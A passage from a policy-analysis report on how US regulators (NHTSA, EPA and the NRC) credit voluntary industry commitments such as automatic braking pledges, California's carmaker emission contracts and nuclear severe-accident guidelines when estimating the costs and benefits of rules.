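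Carmakers mostly disputed how hard it would be to bring AEB up to the new standard, not whether cars would have it. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, their trade association, told NHTSA that it had underestimated the changes needed to avoid crashes at higher speeds. It said that existing electrical systems might not be able to handle more sensors and processing, and that companies could not know whether software alone would be enough until they had reviewed their whole systems. The Alliance also doubted that a complete ban on contact was practicable, and warned that it would be complicated to stop cars from braking when there was no danger.

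This challenged the baseline as well as the timetable. NHTSA's low cost estimate depends on the hardware in 95% of cars already being good enough. If the Alliance was right, NHTSA had credited carmakers with equipment that was installed but inadequate. Still, at the 7% discount rate, costs would have to be 17 times higher, or about $400 per vehicle, before the rule stopped producing a net benefit. False braking is a more serious objection because it could cause crashes, which would reduce the benefits too.

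The Alliance, Honda, Nissan and Mitsubishi asked for at least seven years to comply. Safety groups wanted a shorter deadline. Consumer Reports suggested one year for everything except pedestrian braking in the dark, and two years for that. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a group of consumer and insurance interests, argued that carmakers needed less time because new vehicles already had the components. Both sides drew on the industry's voluntary progress. The safety groups used it to argue that little work remained, while the carmakers used it to argue that the remaining work was of a different kind.

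NHTSA partly agreed with the carmakers and extended the deadline to five years for all requirements. It had proposed three years for most of them and four for the hardest pedestrian tests. It called the requirements "technology-forcing" and accepted that most vehicles on sale did not meet all of them. A shorter deadline would have made companies redesign equipment outside their normal product cycle, at much greater expense. The $354 million estimate therefore depends on both the longer deadline and the voluntary equipment. NHTSA refused to lower the standard in exchange for an earlier date, because that would have substantially reduced the long-run benefits.

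Stellantis, which commented under its older name FCA, complained that NHTSA had left out the cost of better headlights, which some cars might need to detect pedestrians at night. NHTSA replied that the rule does not require better headlights and that companies could use better sensors or stronger brakes instead. That is true, but it doesn't fully answer the complaint, because those alternatives also cost money.

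### The court case and the proposed delay

The Alliance, Toyota, Volkswagen and Scuderia Cameron Glickenhaus, a small sports car maker, asked NHTSA to reconsider the rule. In November 2024 NHTSA clarified the requirements for warning signals and corrected an error in one pedestrian test, but denied the other requests. The Alliance's president, John Bozzella, called the decision "disastrous" and said it would make vehicles more expensive without really improving safety (quoted in Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*).

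On 17 January 2025 the Alliance for Automotive Innovation asked the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. to review the rule. Its *Petition for Review* (2025) gives no arguments, so it is not clear whether the Alliance would challenge the cost estimate or the baseline behind it. Three days later the new Trump administration froze pending regulations, and NHTSA postponed the November changes until March. The Transportation Department then asked the court to put the case on hold while it reviewed the rule, and the court agreed at the end of February. The case was still on hold in April 2026, according to Harris and colleagues.

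On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed to give most carmakers until September 2031, and small manufacturers until September 2032, to comply with the automatic braking rule. The 2029 deadline remains the law unless NHTSA finalises the change, despite the headline of its announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. The public has 60 days to comment once the proposal appears in the Federal Register. NHTSA has kept the performance standard, but it is also asking for evidence on whether the rule is practicable and on the risks of unexpected braking.

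NHTSA's reason for the delay is that AEB "has not progressed as much as expected". In preliminary tests, 2025 models had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speeds and in low light. This gives some support to the carmakers' argument that the standard was harder to meet than NHTSA had thought. It also supports NHTSA's 2024 decision not to credit carmakers with better performance. Cars still struggled with these tests a year after NHTSA had ordered companies to pass them, so it is hard to believe that nearly all cars would have passed by 2029 without a rule. This evidence is limited because carmakers design models years in advance and had little time to respond to the 2024 rule.

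Safety groups oppose the delay. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called it unnecessary and found it odd that the department was also speeding up the deployment of self-driving cars, which rely on automatic braking (quoted in Perez 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*).

NHTSA's 2024 estimates imply that two model years of vehicles that don't meet the standard would lead to up to 724 more deaths over those vehicles' lifetimes. The actual number depends on how many vehicles would meet the standard before they had to. An analyst assessing the proposed two-year delay must therefore estimate again what carmakers would do voluntarily. This time the rule is part of the baseline, and the proposal would replace two years of required performance with whatever carmakers choose to deliver. The more voluntary improvement the analyst assumes, the less harm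 the delay appears to do. NHTSA's tests of 2025 models are a reason to assume little voluntary improvement.

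## California's emission agreements with carmakers

Only five carmakers had signed agreements with California to cut greenhouse gas emissions from their cars faster than federal standards then required. In its 2021 no-rule baseline, which it called the no-action scenario, EPA assumed that these five would keep their agreements and that all other carmakers would meet only the federal standards. NHTSA could credit the whole industry with automatic braking because nearly every carmaker had promised it.

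### How the agreements came about

In 2012 EPA set greenhouse gas standards for cars that tightened every year until 2025. California had its own standards but let carmakers comply by meeting the federal ones. In 2018 the Trump administration proposed to weaken the federal standards and to stop California from enforcing its own.

In July 2019, Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen accepted a compromise offered by the California Air Resources Board (CARB). Cooke (2019), in *California Strikes Deal with Four Automakers*, put their share of car sales at 30%. The federal government withdrew California's authority that September in the first part of its SAFE rule, and weakened the national standards in April 2020 in the second. Volvo joined the other four, and the agreements became final in August 2020. According to IVN's *Five Automakers Finalize Deal with California to Clean Up Car Emissions*, General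 Motors, Fiat Chrysler and Toyota stayed out, and California pledged to stop buying their cars.

The companies agreed to cut average emissions by 3.7% a year through model year 2026, as the law firm Beveridge & Diamond reported in *Major Automakers Negotiate Emissions Agreement-in-Principle with California*. The target applied to all the new cars and light trucks they sold nationwide. The federal standards under the SAFE rule tightened by only about 1.5% a year.

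The promised yearly cut of 3.7% was somewhat weaker than it appears. Until 2024 each battery-electric car counted as two, and a company could use this bonus to cover up to one percentage point of the cut, leaving about 2.7% for real improvements. The bonus may help explain why EPA later placed the agreements about halfway between the 2012 standards and the SAFE rule, while CARB's *Framework Agreements on Clean Cars* described the pace as about the same as under the Obama-era programme.

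Each company also made promises about electric cars in a separate appendix, which CARB keeps confidential because it covers production plans. If an agency counted those promises, the public could not check whether it did so correctly.

### What made the agreements enforceable

The agreements are contracts, and EPA describes all five as identical. In the *Settlement Agreement* (2020) with Volvo, CARB agreed not to enforce California's stricter standards against the company for model years 2021 to 2026, and Volvo agreed not to challenge those standards in court or help the federal government defend the SAFE rule. Thirteen other states that had adopted California's standards sent letters accepting the same arrangement.

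Volvo has to send CARB its sales and emissions data by 15 May after each model year. If it misses a target, it can cover the gap with saved or purchased credits, or carry the shortfall forward for up to three model years. It is in breach only if a shortfall remains after that. It then has 60 days to propose a plan that fully makes up for the extra emissions, and if it doesn't, CARB can write the plan itself. CARB can enforce the plan in a California court.

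The plan can consist entirely of payments into a fund for electric vehicles and other emission cuts, at prices similar to those in carbon markets. If paying costs less than building cleaner cars, Volvo could settle a breach this way and still sell a dirtier fleet than EPA assumed. An analyst should therefore not assume that emissions will meet a target just because it is enforceable.

The contract also addresses a problem that arises when only some companies make a promise. Under the federal programme, a carmaker that beats the standard earns credits, which it can sell to one that falls short. A signatory could have earned extra federal credits by keeping its promise to California, then sold them to a competitor that would pollute more as a result, so national emissions might hardly have fallen.

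To prevent this, CARB makes Volvo keep a second set of accounts that includes its purchases and sales of federal credits. Volvo has to bring that balance to zero or above, so it can't freely sell the surplus that its promise creates. Without a protection like this, an analyst who counted the signatories' commitments in the baseline would also have to estimate how much less their competitors would cut emissions.

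### How EPA counted the agreements

EPA's *Revised 2023 and Later Model Year Light-Duty Vehicle Greenhouse Gas Emissions Standards* (2021) reversed the SAFE rule and set stricter standards for model years 2023 to 2026. For its no-action scenario, EPA assumed that the signatories, with about 28% of sales, would meet the targets in their agreements and that other carmakers would meet the SAFE standards. The agency modelled the two groups separately because the signatories also had more generous bonuses for electric cars, then combined the results, weighted by sales.

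EPA thus gave full credit to the signatories and none to the other carmakers. It did so before the first yearly report under the agreements was due, in May 2022. NHTSA had also relied on the automatic braking commitment before the first results came in, but EPA, unlike NHTSA, had signed, enforceable contracts.

Giving the other carmakers no credit may have been too harsh. EPA wrote that carmakers had designed the vehicles for the first years of its rule before the SAFE standards existed, and that the industry had kept investing beyond what those standards required. It also cited many companies' plans to build more electric cars. These are reasons to expect some carmakers to exceed the federal minimum without signing an agreement, although a company can drop a production plan much more easily than a contract.

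EPA also used the agreements as evidence that its new standards were achievable, because companies with nearly 30% of the market had committed to cleaner cars than the SAFE rule required. This does not count the agreements twice, since feasibility depends on what companies could do, while the baseline depends on what they would do without the rule.

NHTSA, which sets fuel economy standards separately, followed in 2022 with its rule for model years 2024 to 2026. The agency appears to have counted the agreements in its no-action scenario too, but it is not clear how much they changed the rule's estimated costs and benefits.

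### How much difference the agreements made

EPA estimated that its rule would produce net benefits of $120 billion to $190 billion through 2050, depending on the discount rate. These figures already account for the agreements. The emission targets for model year 2026 allow a rough estimate of how much the agreements mattered.

The SAFE standards would have allowed an average of about 207 grams of carbon dioxide per mile, and EPA's new standards allow 161. The formulas in the agreements give about 179 for a fleet with EPA's expected mix of cars and trucks. The table assumes that every carmaker has this mix and ignores credits and bonuses.

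| Who gets credit in the baseline | Average target without the new rule | Cut due to the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 207 g/mile | 46 g/mile |
| Signatories only, as EPA assumed | 199 g/mile | 38 g/mile |
| Every carmaker | 179 g/mile | 18 g/mile |

Counting the five signatories' commitments in the no-rule baseline reduces the emission cut attributed to the rule by about a sixth. Treating the whole industry as if it had made the same commitments would have reduced it by about three-fifths.

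Doubts about whether the signatories would keep their word also have little effect on the result. If an analyst lowered their credit from 100% to 75%, the cut due to the rule would rise from 38 to about 40 grams. In the earlier example, where the promise covered 90% of cars, the same change more than tripled the lives saved by the rule. When a promise covers only about a quarter of the market, getting coverage right matters much more than estimating persistence precisely.

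Separating the companies also shows who would bear the cost, which an industry average would hide. On these figures, EPA's rule requires each signatory to cut an extra 18 grams and every other carmaker to cut an extra 46 grams.

Modeling signatories separately from other carmakers can, however, magnify a mistake elsewhere in the model, as it did with "off-cycle" credits. Carmakers earn these for equipment, such as efficient alternators, whose savings don't show up in the standard emissions tests. In its proposal, EPA assumed that every company would use as many of these credits as it could. Signatories could use 15 grams per mile with or without the rule, so the rule added nothing to their costs. Other companies went from 10 grams to 15 under the rule, at more than $70 per gram, which added about $350 per vehicle.

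Commenters objected that this made the cost of optional credits unreasonably high. In the final rule, EPA limited the credits to 10 grams in both scenarios and lowered their price by about $30 per gram. It kept the division between signatories and other carmakers.

### What happened when federal policy changed

Neither Volvo nor CARB can change or end the agreement without the other's consent, with a few exceptions. Volvo can leave if CARB gives another carmaker better terms, or if one of the other states starts enforcing California's standards against it. The agreement also ends automatically once national standards at least as strict begin to apply.

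EPA's 2021 rule probably met that last condition. The table compares the two sets of targets in grams per mile. The agreement's figures are for a car and a truck of the average size that CARB used elsewhere in the contract, while EPA's are forecasts for the whole industry, so differences of one or two grams mean little.

| Model year | Cars: agreement | Cars: EPA rule | Light trucks: agreement | Light trucks: EPA rule |
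|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 166 | 232 | 234 |
| 2024 | 158 | 158 | 223 | 222 |
| 2025 | 152 | 149 | 215 | 207 |
| 2026 | 147 | 132 | 207 | 187 |

The federal targets were about as strict as those in the agreements in 2023 and clearly stricter by 2025. On a plain reading, the agreements had ended by 2025 at the latest. A company could dispute whether they had ended earlier, because the two programmes offered different bonuses and credits.

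CarPro's *Six Automakers Still Bound by California Emission Laws*, however, reports that the five signatories and Stellantis must still meet their targets despite the federal rollback. That is hard to reconcile with the termination clause, at least for the original five. CarPro is a car-buying site and a weak source on a legal question, but no public ruling appears to settle the matter.

In February 2026, EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026) repealed all federal greenhouse gas standards for vehicles, effective in April, going much further than the federal government had in 2020. If the agreements had already ended, the repeal did not revive them, because the termination clause has no provision for that. In that case, EPA's 2021 rule had replaced a promise that would otherwise have continued through model year 2026, and the repeal left neither the rule nor the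 promise in place. An agency considering repealing a rule therefore can't assume that companies will return to the promises they made before it.

The impact analysis for the repeal, EPA (2026), includes scenarios that assume lower fuel prices and that count only the first two and a half years of fuel costs. Counting the agreements in the baseline could not have changed the long-run results much. Even if they were still in force, they covered no model year after 2026, and carmakers had planned their 2026 models long before the repeal.

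The same limit applied in 2021, when EPA counted benefits through 2050 but the contracts could support its baseline only for cars built through model year 2026. An analyst would need another reason to assume that signatories would keep their emissions that low afterwards, such as the cost of redesigning cars or what buyers want.

### How much more a contract is worth than a pledge

Unlike the carmakers that promised automatic braking, Volvo could not leave its contract just because the threat of regulation had become less credible. That justifies treating the contract as more likely to last than a public pledge with the same target. The contract also lists most of the events that could end it, so an analyst can estimate how likely each one is.

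But the strength of a contract depends on whether the other side is willing and able to enforce it. California is now trying to enforce a later agreement, the Clean Truck Partnership. In October 2025 it sued four truck makers for breach of contract (CARB, *California Air Resources Board v. Daimler Truck North America LLC, et al*, 2025). One of them, Volvo Group, is a separate company from Volvo Cars. The state wants the court to make the companies carry out the agreement or, failing that, to cancel it.

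Four large companies had signed that contract, and California still ended up in court over it. An analyst who had set persistence at 1 because of the signatures would have been too confident. The contract does give California a legal claim, which a public pledge would not have. If the court orders the truck makers to perform, that would be a good reason to give contracts more credit in future baselines. If it cancels the agreement, the signatures will have produced only a few years of delay and a lawsuit.

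## The nuclear regulator's method for crediting industry initiatives

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US nuclear power plants, has a written procedure for deciding how much credit to give voluntary action. The procedure specifies which calculations to run and what evidence to look at, which goes further than EPA's guidance that analysts state what they assume companies will do.

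The NRC calls voluntary measures "industry initiatives", and many are joint programmes. *The Use by Industry of Voluntary Initiatives in the Regulatory Process* (Travers, 1999) describes one in which plants inspect and repair parts inside the reactor vessel that tend to crack with age. Every owner of a boiling-water reactor joined and committed to follow the programme or tell the NRC where its plant departed from it.

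The NRC does not accept initiatives in place of rules needed for "adequate protection", the basic level of safety it must ensure. Travers, then the NRC's senior staff official, thought relying on commitments for this would be inappropriate. The NRC also does not consider cost when deciding whether to impose such a rule on existing plants, so crediting an initiative could not change the outcome. Credit matters mainly for rules that would improve safety beyond this level, which the NRC must justify by weighing benefits against costs.

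### The 1995 policy of no credit

The NRC had no formal policy on crediting initiatives until November 1995, when it revised its guidelines for regulatory analysis, NUREG/BR-0058, for the second time. Analysts were to give initiatives no credit in the main estimate, then show the results with full credit for comparison.

Travers (1999) notes in *Treatment of Voluntary Initiatives in Regulatory Analyses* that most initiatives were discretionary and that the NRC could not enforce them. A plant could weaken one without the NRC knowing. Vague terms might loosen over time, vary between plants or survive in only part of the industry. The commissioners had raised this worry about "backsliding" when debating an earlier rule on plant maintenance. Travers expected the problem to grow as deregulation pushed electricity companies to compete on cost.

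These are good reasons for giving less than full credit, but they don't show that every plant would abandon its initiatives, which a credit of zero implies. The NRC chose zero out of prudence, but a baseline is supposed to be a forecast. When an analyst builds caution into it, officials have a harder time seeing how much of a rule's estimated benefit comes from that caution.

The policy also had an odd exception. If voluntary programmes had fully solved a problem, under the guidelines there was no need to turn them into regulations, which Travers acknowledged was equivalent to giving them credit. Programmes that solved most of a problem still received no credit in the main estimate.

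### The commissioners' argument over measured credit

In December 1997, while considering a proposed rule on the safety of reactors during shutdowns, the commissioners asked the staff to review the policy. Travers proposed "measured credit" in July 1999. Analysts would decide how much credit to give each initiative based on its characteristics and how sure the NRC could be of its scope and duration.

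All four commissioners approved the change that August. In *Staff Requirements*, the Commission's secretary, Vietti-Cook (1999), told the staff to make the treatment of initiatives "consistent and predictable". But the voting record, *Treatment of Voluntary Initiatives in Regulatory Analyses* (NRC, 1999), shows that three of them had different concerns.

Commissioner McGaffigan called the change long overdue. He repeated his earlier complaint that ruling out credit for voluntary action forces the agency to "ignore reality". His complaint is a strong argument for giving some credit, since plants were already carrying out many of these measures, but a weaker one for giving full credit, because the baseline also has to describe what plants will do in future years.

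Commissioner Merrifield objected to the staff's prediction that competition would make backsliding worse. He had heard reasonable arguments that competition would instead reward well-run plants and make companies less willing to risk shutdowns ordered by the regulator. He wanted the staff to make such predictions only with well-founded evidence. McGaffigan agreed, and suspected that the staff were reluctant to credit initiatives fairly.

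Merrifield was right that the staff had given no evidence of backsliding, but he gave no evidence that plants would keep their initiatives. Assuming they will is also a prediction, and a lack of evidence for backsliding does not justify it. The staff had warned that plants could weaken an initiative without the NRC's knowledge. If so, the lack of recorded backsliding would mean little unless somebody had been checking.

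Commissioner Diaz wanted credit to depend on guidelines the NRC was then planning, which would cover how it tracked, inspected and enforced initiatives that took the place of rules. Programmes that fully met the guidelines would get full credit, and others would get partial credit according to how much of the guidelines they met.

This would have made credit less dependent on guesses about companies' motives. But a regulator's ability to detect a broken promise is different from the chance that a company will keep it. Plants might continue a cheap and useful practice for decades without any inspection, and that practice could receive too little credit under Diaz's test. An analyst would also have to include the cost of inspections in the baseline.

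It was also unclear how the NRC would enforce an initiative. In the NRC's record of a May 1999 vote, *The Use by Industry of Voluntary Initiatives in the Regulatory Process*, Merrifield complained that staff papers disagreed about this. One paper relied on formal notices that a plant had deviated from its commitment, while another relied on quality-assurance rules and the Atomic Energy Act. Chairman Jackson asked what would happen to plants that did not fully commit to an initiative and so were not subject to enforcement.

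The NRC (2000) published proposed guidelines for comment the following July and drew opposition from both sides. In its *Comments on the Proposed Guidelines for Including Industry Initiatives*, Public Citizen, which later petitioned for automatic braking, called reliance on initiatives a retreat from regulation. Entergy (2000), a nuclear plant operator, thought the guidelines were unnecessary because informal cooperation had generally gone well.

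In August 2001 the staff withdrew the proposal, and the commissioners did not object (Vietti-Cook 2001, *Staff Requirements*). The standard that Diaz had tied full credit to therefore never took effect. Analysts had only four factors that the Commission had approved as an interim test.

### How the procedure works

Revision 4 of the guidelines, from September 2004, appears to be the latest version that the NRC has issued in final form. Its procedure has four steps:

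1. Calculate the rule's benefits and costs with no credit for the initiative.
2. Calculate them again with full credit.
3. If the rule has a net benefit in both cases, or a net cost in both, and the recommendation stays the same, stop and report the results as a range.
4. Otherwise, estimate how much credit the initiative deserves, recalculate, and base the recommendation on that result.

The first two results have equal weight. This reversed the 1995 policy, under which the result with no credit for industry initiatives was the main one. Equal weight does not mean that the true value lies halfway between the two results, so their average is not a forecast.

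Suppose a safeguard would prevent $100 million of harm and cost $60 million if every plant adopted it. Plants that account for 80% of both the prevented harm and the cost have promised to adopt it. A rule requiring it everywhere would add $15 million of fixed costs, such as paperwork.

| Credit | Benefits | Costs | Net benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100m | $75m | $25m |
| Full | $20m | $27m | −$7m |

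The conclusion depends on the credit, so the analyst has to estimate it. The NRC's procedure does not include a break-even calculation, but one would make this step easier. Here the rule breaks even at a credit of about 0.78, so the analyst can focus on whether the initiative deserves more or less than that, which is easier to defend than an exact figure. If the fixed costs were $5 million, net benefits would range from $3 million to $35 million, and the analyst could stop after the second calculation.

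NHTSA could probably have stopped there too, since its 2024 braking rule appears to have a large net benefit whether the industry's voluntary commitment gets no credit or full credit. The NRC's procedure would have required NHTSA to show both results, so readers would not have had to piece together its assumptions from scattered passages.

### When stopping early gives the wrong answer

The NRC's third step assumes that a rule that passes with no credit and with full credit would also pass with any amount in between. That holds if the plants that drop an initiative are typical of those that promised it. But the plants most likely to drop it are those where it costs the most. The table gives made-up figures for three groups of plants.

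| Plants | Harm the safeguard prevents | Cost of the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Made no promise | $10m | $5m |
| Promised, and it is cheap for them | $50m | $10m |
| Promised, but it is expensive for them | $50m | $58m |

With no credit for industry initiatives, the rule covers all three groups and has benefits of $110 million and costs of $73 million. With full credit, it affects only the first group and has benefits of $10 million and costs of $5 million. Its benefits exceed its costs in both cases, so the analyst does no further analysis.

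But suppose that without a rule the second group would keep its promise and the third would not. The rule would then change what the first and third groups do. It would cost $63 million and produce $60 million of benefits, so it would fail the cost-benefit test. An analyst can detect this by adding a third calculation in which only the plants with low costs keep their promise.

### The four factors behind the best estimate

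If the conclusion depends on the credit, the NRC tells analysts to consider four characteristics of the initiative.

**Sunk and recurring costs.** Plants are more likely to continue an initiative if they have already paid most of its cost, or if it costs little to maintain. A plant saves almost nothing by ceasing to use a backup pump it has already installed, but it saves money each time it skips annual operator retraining. Automatic braking has both kinds of cost, since carmakers design it into a model once but must buy sensors for every car.

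Sunk costs also affect the calculation that gives no credit for voluntary actions. The NRC's 2017 draft appendix *Special Circumstances and Relationship to Other Procedural Requirements* lists earlier voluntary actions among the costs that analysts should leave out. A rule that requires plants to keep using equipment they already own therefore has a low cost, and without credit for voluntary actions, the equipment's whole benefit is attributed to the rule. This makes the rule look very good, but it assumes that plants would otherwise give up a safeguard that costs them almost nothing.

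The NRC gives two reasons for trusting written commitments more than informal practices. A plant is more likely to continue something it has committed to in writing, and the NRC can respond if it doesn't. The second reason is limited by a burden of proof that Travers noted: the NRC would have to show that the plant's failure affected safety. A written commitment therefore deserves more credit than an informal practice but less than California's contracts with carmakers, which a court can enforce.

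**Standard practice.** Credit should be higher if an initiative is uncontroversial and normal in the industry. Analysts can look at how many plants take part, how long the programme has run, how effective it has been and whether it matches industry codes. This can count participation twice. If only 60% of plants take part, the analyst has already reduced the initiative's estimated protection to reflect 60% coverage. Low participation should reduce the credit further only to the extent that it suggests participating plants may drop out.

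The **scope and schedule** factor applies to initiatives that are still in progress. An initiative is more likely to be available in the future if the industry has defined it clearly and it is due to start soon. The 2016 braking commitment would have had a mixed score when NHTSA relied on it in January 2017, because its test and target were precise but its first deadline was more than five years away.

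The first factor is evidence about persistence, and the second about both persistence and adherence. The third and fourth also involve how much protection the initiative offers. The NRC gives no weights for combining the factors and no scale for turning them into a number. Two careful analysts could choose credits of 0.5 and 0.9 for the same initiative, which in the first example would lead to opposite conclusions. McGaffigan expected the method at least to make the staff's judgment "transparent, and subject to debate in the rulemaking process". That depends on analysts publishing their reasoning on each factor as well as the final credit.

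The NRC staff added a fifth factor in their draft of Revision 5 of the *Regulatory Analysis Guidelines of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. Analysts would also consider whether the industry had formally made an initiative mandatory through a committee of the Nuclear Energy Institute, its trade association. A company that drops such an initiative breaks an agreement with its peers, though not necessarily a promise to the regulator. The draft does not specify how much extra credit a mandatory initiative should receive, or what the committee does to a company that fails to comply.

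### Risk models that already include voluntary measures

The NRC also warns that the first calculation can be wrong if the data behind it already reflect voluntary measures. Analysts often estimate a rule's safety benefit with a probabilistic risk assessment, a model that calculates the likelihood and severity of different accidents at a plant. Many of its inputs, such as equipment failure rates, come from operating experience. If plants have been doing extra maintenance voluntarily, the recorded failure rates are already lower because of it.

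Suppose accidents would cost an average of $10 million a year if plants took no voluntary measures. The voluntary measures already in place reduce this to $6 million. A rule would make those measures compulsory and add others, reducing it to $3 million. The rule is therefore worth $7 million a year with no credit for the voluntary measures and $3 million with full credit. But a model of the plants as they run today starts from $6 million. Unless the analyst removes the voluntary measures from the model, the calculation labelled "no credit" will also give $3 million.

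This can cause several mistakes:

- The two calculations give the same benefits, so the analyst may stop when the true conclusion depends on the credit.
- The analyst may take the $3 million and deduct something for the voluntary measures, counting them twice. A deduction of 40% would leave only $1.8 million.
- If the analyst includes the full cost of the existing measures in the "no credit" calculation but not their benefits, the rule will look worse than it should on any consistent baseline.

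The solution is to remove the voluntary measures from the model before calculating the result with no credit. Travers acknowledged that this can be difficult. A failure rate reflects everything a plant did, and the data may not show how much one programme affected it. He expected some credit to remain in many of the estimates that were supposed to have none. If so, the NRC's ranges are too narrow and understate how much a rule's value depends on what plants do voluntarily.

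NHTSA had the opposite problem, because most of its crash data came from before the automatic braking commitment took effect. Either way, the analyst has to know which voluntary measures were in place when the data were collected.

### Which version applies now

Revision 5 never became final, although the 2018 text has "Final Report" on its cover. The commissioners returned it for changes in 2019, and the staff resubmitted it in January 2020. In May 2024 the commissioners approved a staff request to withdraw it. *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2024) directed the staff to rewrite it to match the 2023 version of Circular A-4. OMB revoked that version nine months later, and no final replacement for Revision 5 appears to have followed.

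The staff still use the draft, however. The NRC's *Regulatory Analysis for the Final Rule* (2026), on a new licensing route for advanced reactors, cites Revision 5 as "issued January 2020", the month the staff resubmitted it.

The 2018 text of Revision 5 contradicts itself, which could matter for a rule that overlaps with an initiative. One passage repeats the four-step procedure, with equal weight for the first two results. Under the passage just before it, analysts should give voluntary actions no credit in the main estimate, as in 1995, but should also assume that plants are already carrying out their written commitments, which in effect gives those full credit. An analyst could use Revision 5 to justify no credit, full credit or something in between for a written commitment. Revision 4 is the safer guide until the NRC resolves the contradiction.

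The guidelines may soon change again. An executive order of May 2025 requires the NRC to revise its regulations and guidance wholesale, as the NRC (2026) noted in an April 2026 rule. The White House now also reviews the NRC's rules before the agency issues them. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *OIRA Tracker Fact Sheet* (2026) lists one rule that had been under review for 358 days. In 2004 the NRC wrote that its rules rarely met the thresholds for the fuller analysis in Circular A-4, so it had mostly relied on its own guidelines. Closer White House review need not change how the NRC treats industry initiatives, since the 2003 Circular also allows for several baselines.

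## Severe accident guidelines at US nuclear plants

In 1999, the NRC's commissioners argued about whether plants would neglect voluntary programmes, but neither side had evidence. Inspectors collected some evidence in 2011, when they checked whether plants had kept a promise from the 1990s to prepare for accidents that damage a reactor's core. Every plant still had the written guidelines it had promised, but fewer than half had a system for reviewing them regularly, and about two in five did not include them in drills.

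### What the plants promised

Federal rules require plants to have emergency procedures for keeping the core cool. If cooling fails and the core overheats, staff move from those procedures to severe accident management guidelines. The NRC's *Enhancing Reactor Safety in the 21st Century*, the July 2011 report of its task force on the Fukushima accident, explains that command then typically passes from the control room to a Technical Support Center at the plant. Staff try to limit the damage and keep radioactive material inside the containment building, for example by flooding the containment until the water is above the top of the core.

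The industry developed the guidelines after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. In 1990 the NRC encouraged but did not require plants to adopt them. In January 1995 its staff accepted the industry's promise instead of pursuing a rule, and later that year operators made written commitments. Commissioner Baran gives this history in the NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (2015). Plants were to write the guidelines, link them to their emergency plans, add severe accidents to staff training and set up a way to adopt new information. Baran's summary does not mention drills. All plants had guidelines by the end of 1998.

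The NRC assessed a small number of plants in the late 1990s and concluded that the initiative had met its objectives. In 2000 it left the guidelines out of its new inspection programme because they were voluntary and had "no regulatory basis". But a plant risks no penalty for neglecting a voluntary measure, so the regulator has more reason to check voluntary measures than mandatory ones.

### What a decade without accidents could show

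No US reactor suffered core damage between 1998 and 2011, but this doesn't show whether plants kept their promise. The 104 US reactors together ran for about 1,250 reactor-years in twelve years. If a reactor has a core-damage accident once in 20,000 years of operation, the chance of no accident in that time was about 94%. Discarding the guidelines would hardly have changed that chance, because staff use them only after core damage has begun.

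An accident-free record is slightly more informative about a promise to prevent accidents. Suppose keeping the promise holds each plant's accident risk at one in 20,000 a year, and breaking it doubles that risk. The chance of twelve years without an accident at any plant is then 94% if plants keep the promise and 88% if they break it. An analyst who initially thought the two equally likely should be only about 52% confident after those twelve years that plants kept it.

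Automatic braking is different because rear-end crashes injure more than 100,000 people a year, so crash data would soon have shown if carmakers had stopped fitting working automatic brakes. Rare catastrophes produce too little data for this, so someone has to check what companies are doing.

### What the inspectors found

After Fukushima, the task force asked for an inspection of the guidelines at every US plant. The NRC (2011) told Congressman Edward Markey that it had issued the inspection instructions, Temporary Instruction 2515/184, on 29 April and finished the inspections on 27 May. The table gives the main results from the NRC's June 2011 announcement.

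| What inspectors checked | Share of plants |
|---|---|
| The plant has the guidelines | 100% |
| Copies are in the Technical Support Center | 97% |
| Copies are in the control room | 89% |
| Copies are in the offsite emergency center | 71% |
| Staff received initial training | 92% |
| Drills periodically include the guidelines | 61% |
| Procedures for periodic review cover the guidelines | 42% |

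In *Severe Accident Management Guidelines for Nuclear Reactors* (2011), Dave Lochbaum of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that often criticises the industry, counted the answers to all 11 yes-or-no questions and found that 20% were negative. Five plants had no negative answers, while Comanche Peak in Texas and Palisades in Michigan had seven each. Staff received no periodic training at nearly a quarter of plants, and at nearly 10% they could not explain what the guidelines expected them to do.

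The answers in these counts are not equally informative, because inspectors recorded a yes for some plants despite problems described in their notes. The notes for Midwestern plants are in a memo by Lara (2011), *Completion of Temporary Instruction (TI) 2515/184*. At Byron, in Illinois, the inspectors answered yes when asked whether the plant's systems led it to update the guidelines after design changes, but added that the plant was not following the procedure. It had last updated the guidelines in 1997. The Cook plant in Michigan got a yes for having copies of the guidelines in its Technical Support Center, although two were missing and a third was out of date. Clinton, also in Illinois, got a yes for exercises, but each drill involved only one of its five emergency teams, and the plant required just one drill every six years.

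Some negative answers were also too harsh. Braidwood and Byron got a "no" for their offsite emergency centers because the copies there were in binders marked "for information only", though staff could still have used them. But the errors in the plants' favour seem more serious, because they hid outdated or missing instructions.

Baran listed worse cases from elsewhere. At one site, eight of the 33 people in the emergency organisation were not qualified on the guidelines, and two of the four emergency directors had no training in them. Another site had never fully adopted the original 1990s guidance and had held no drill since 1998. Follow-up inspections led to four formal findings, all "green", the lowest level of significance.

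In the NRC's *Summary of Observations*, the inspectors reported that plants had implemented the guidelines inconsistently, but that no single observation posed a significant safety issue. According to the NRC's task force, the inspectors attributed the inconsistency to the programme's voluntary status. The task force did not conclude that the guidelines would have failed if plants had needed them.

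Voluntary status is a plausible explanation but not the only one. The NRC had also stopped routine inspections, and plants might neglect even a legal requirement if nobody checked it. Comparing the guidelines with rules that the NRC rarely inspects would help separate the two causes.

All plants had kept the documents, and nearly all had trained staff once, but regular reviews and drills were much less common. This pattern fits one part of the NRC's method for crediting initiatives, which predicts that plants will keep what they have already paid for and may drop what costs money every year. However, some plants may never have started regular reviews or drills, so the gap may not be entirely due to plants dropping them. If the original commitment did not cover drills, a plant without them did not break it, and the weakness was in the commitment itself.

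An analyst in 2011 could therefore have put adherence at 1 if the promise was to have guidelines, but closer to 0.4 if it was to have a system for keeping them current. Neither number measures the share of protection that plants were delivering, since an old guideline may still help in an accident. Inspectors can establish whether staff have practised a procedure, but not how much radiation it would contain.

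### The staff's case for a requirement

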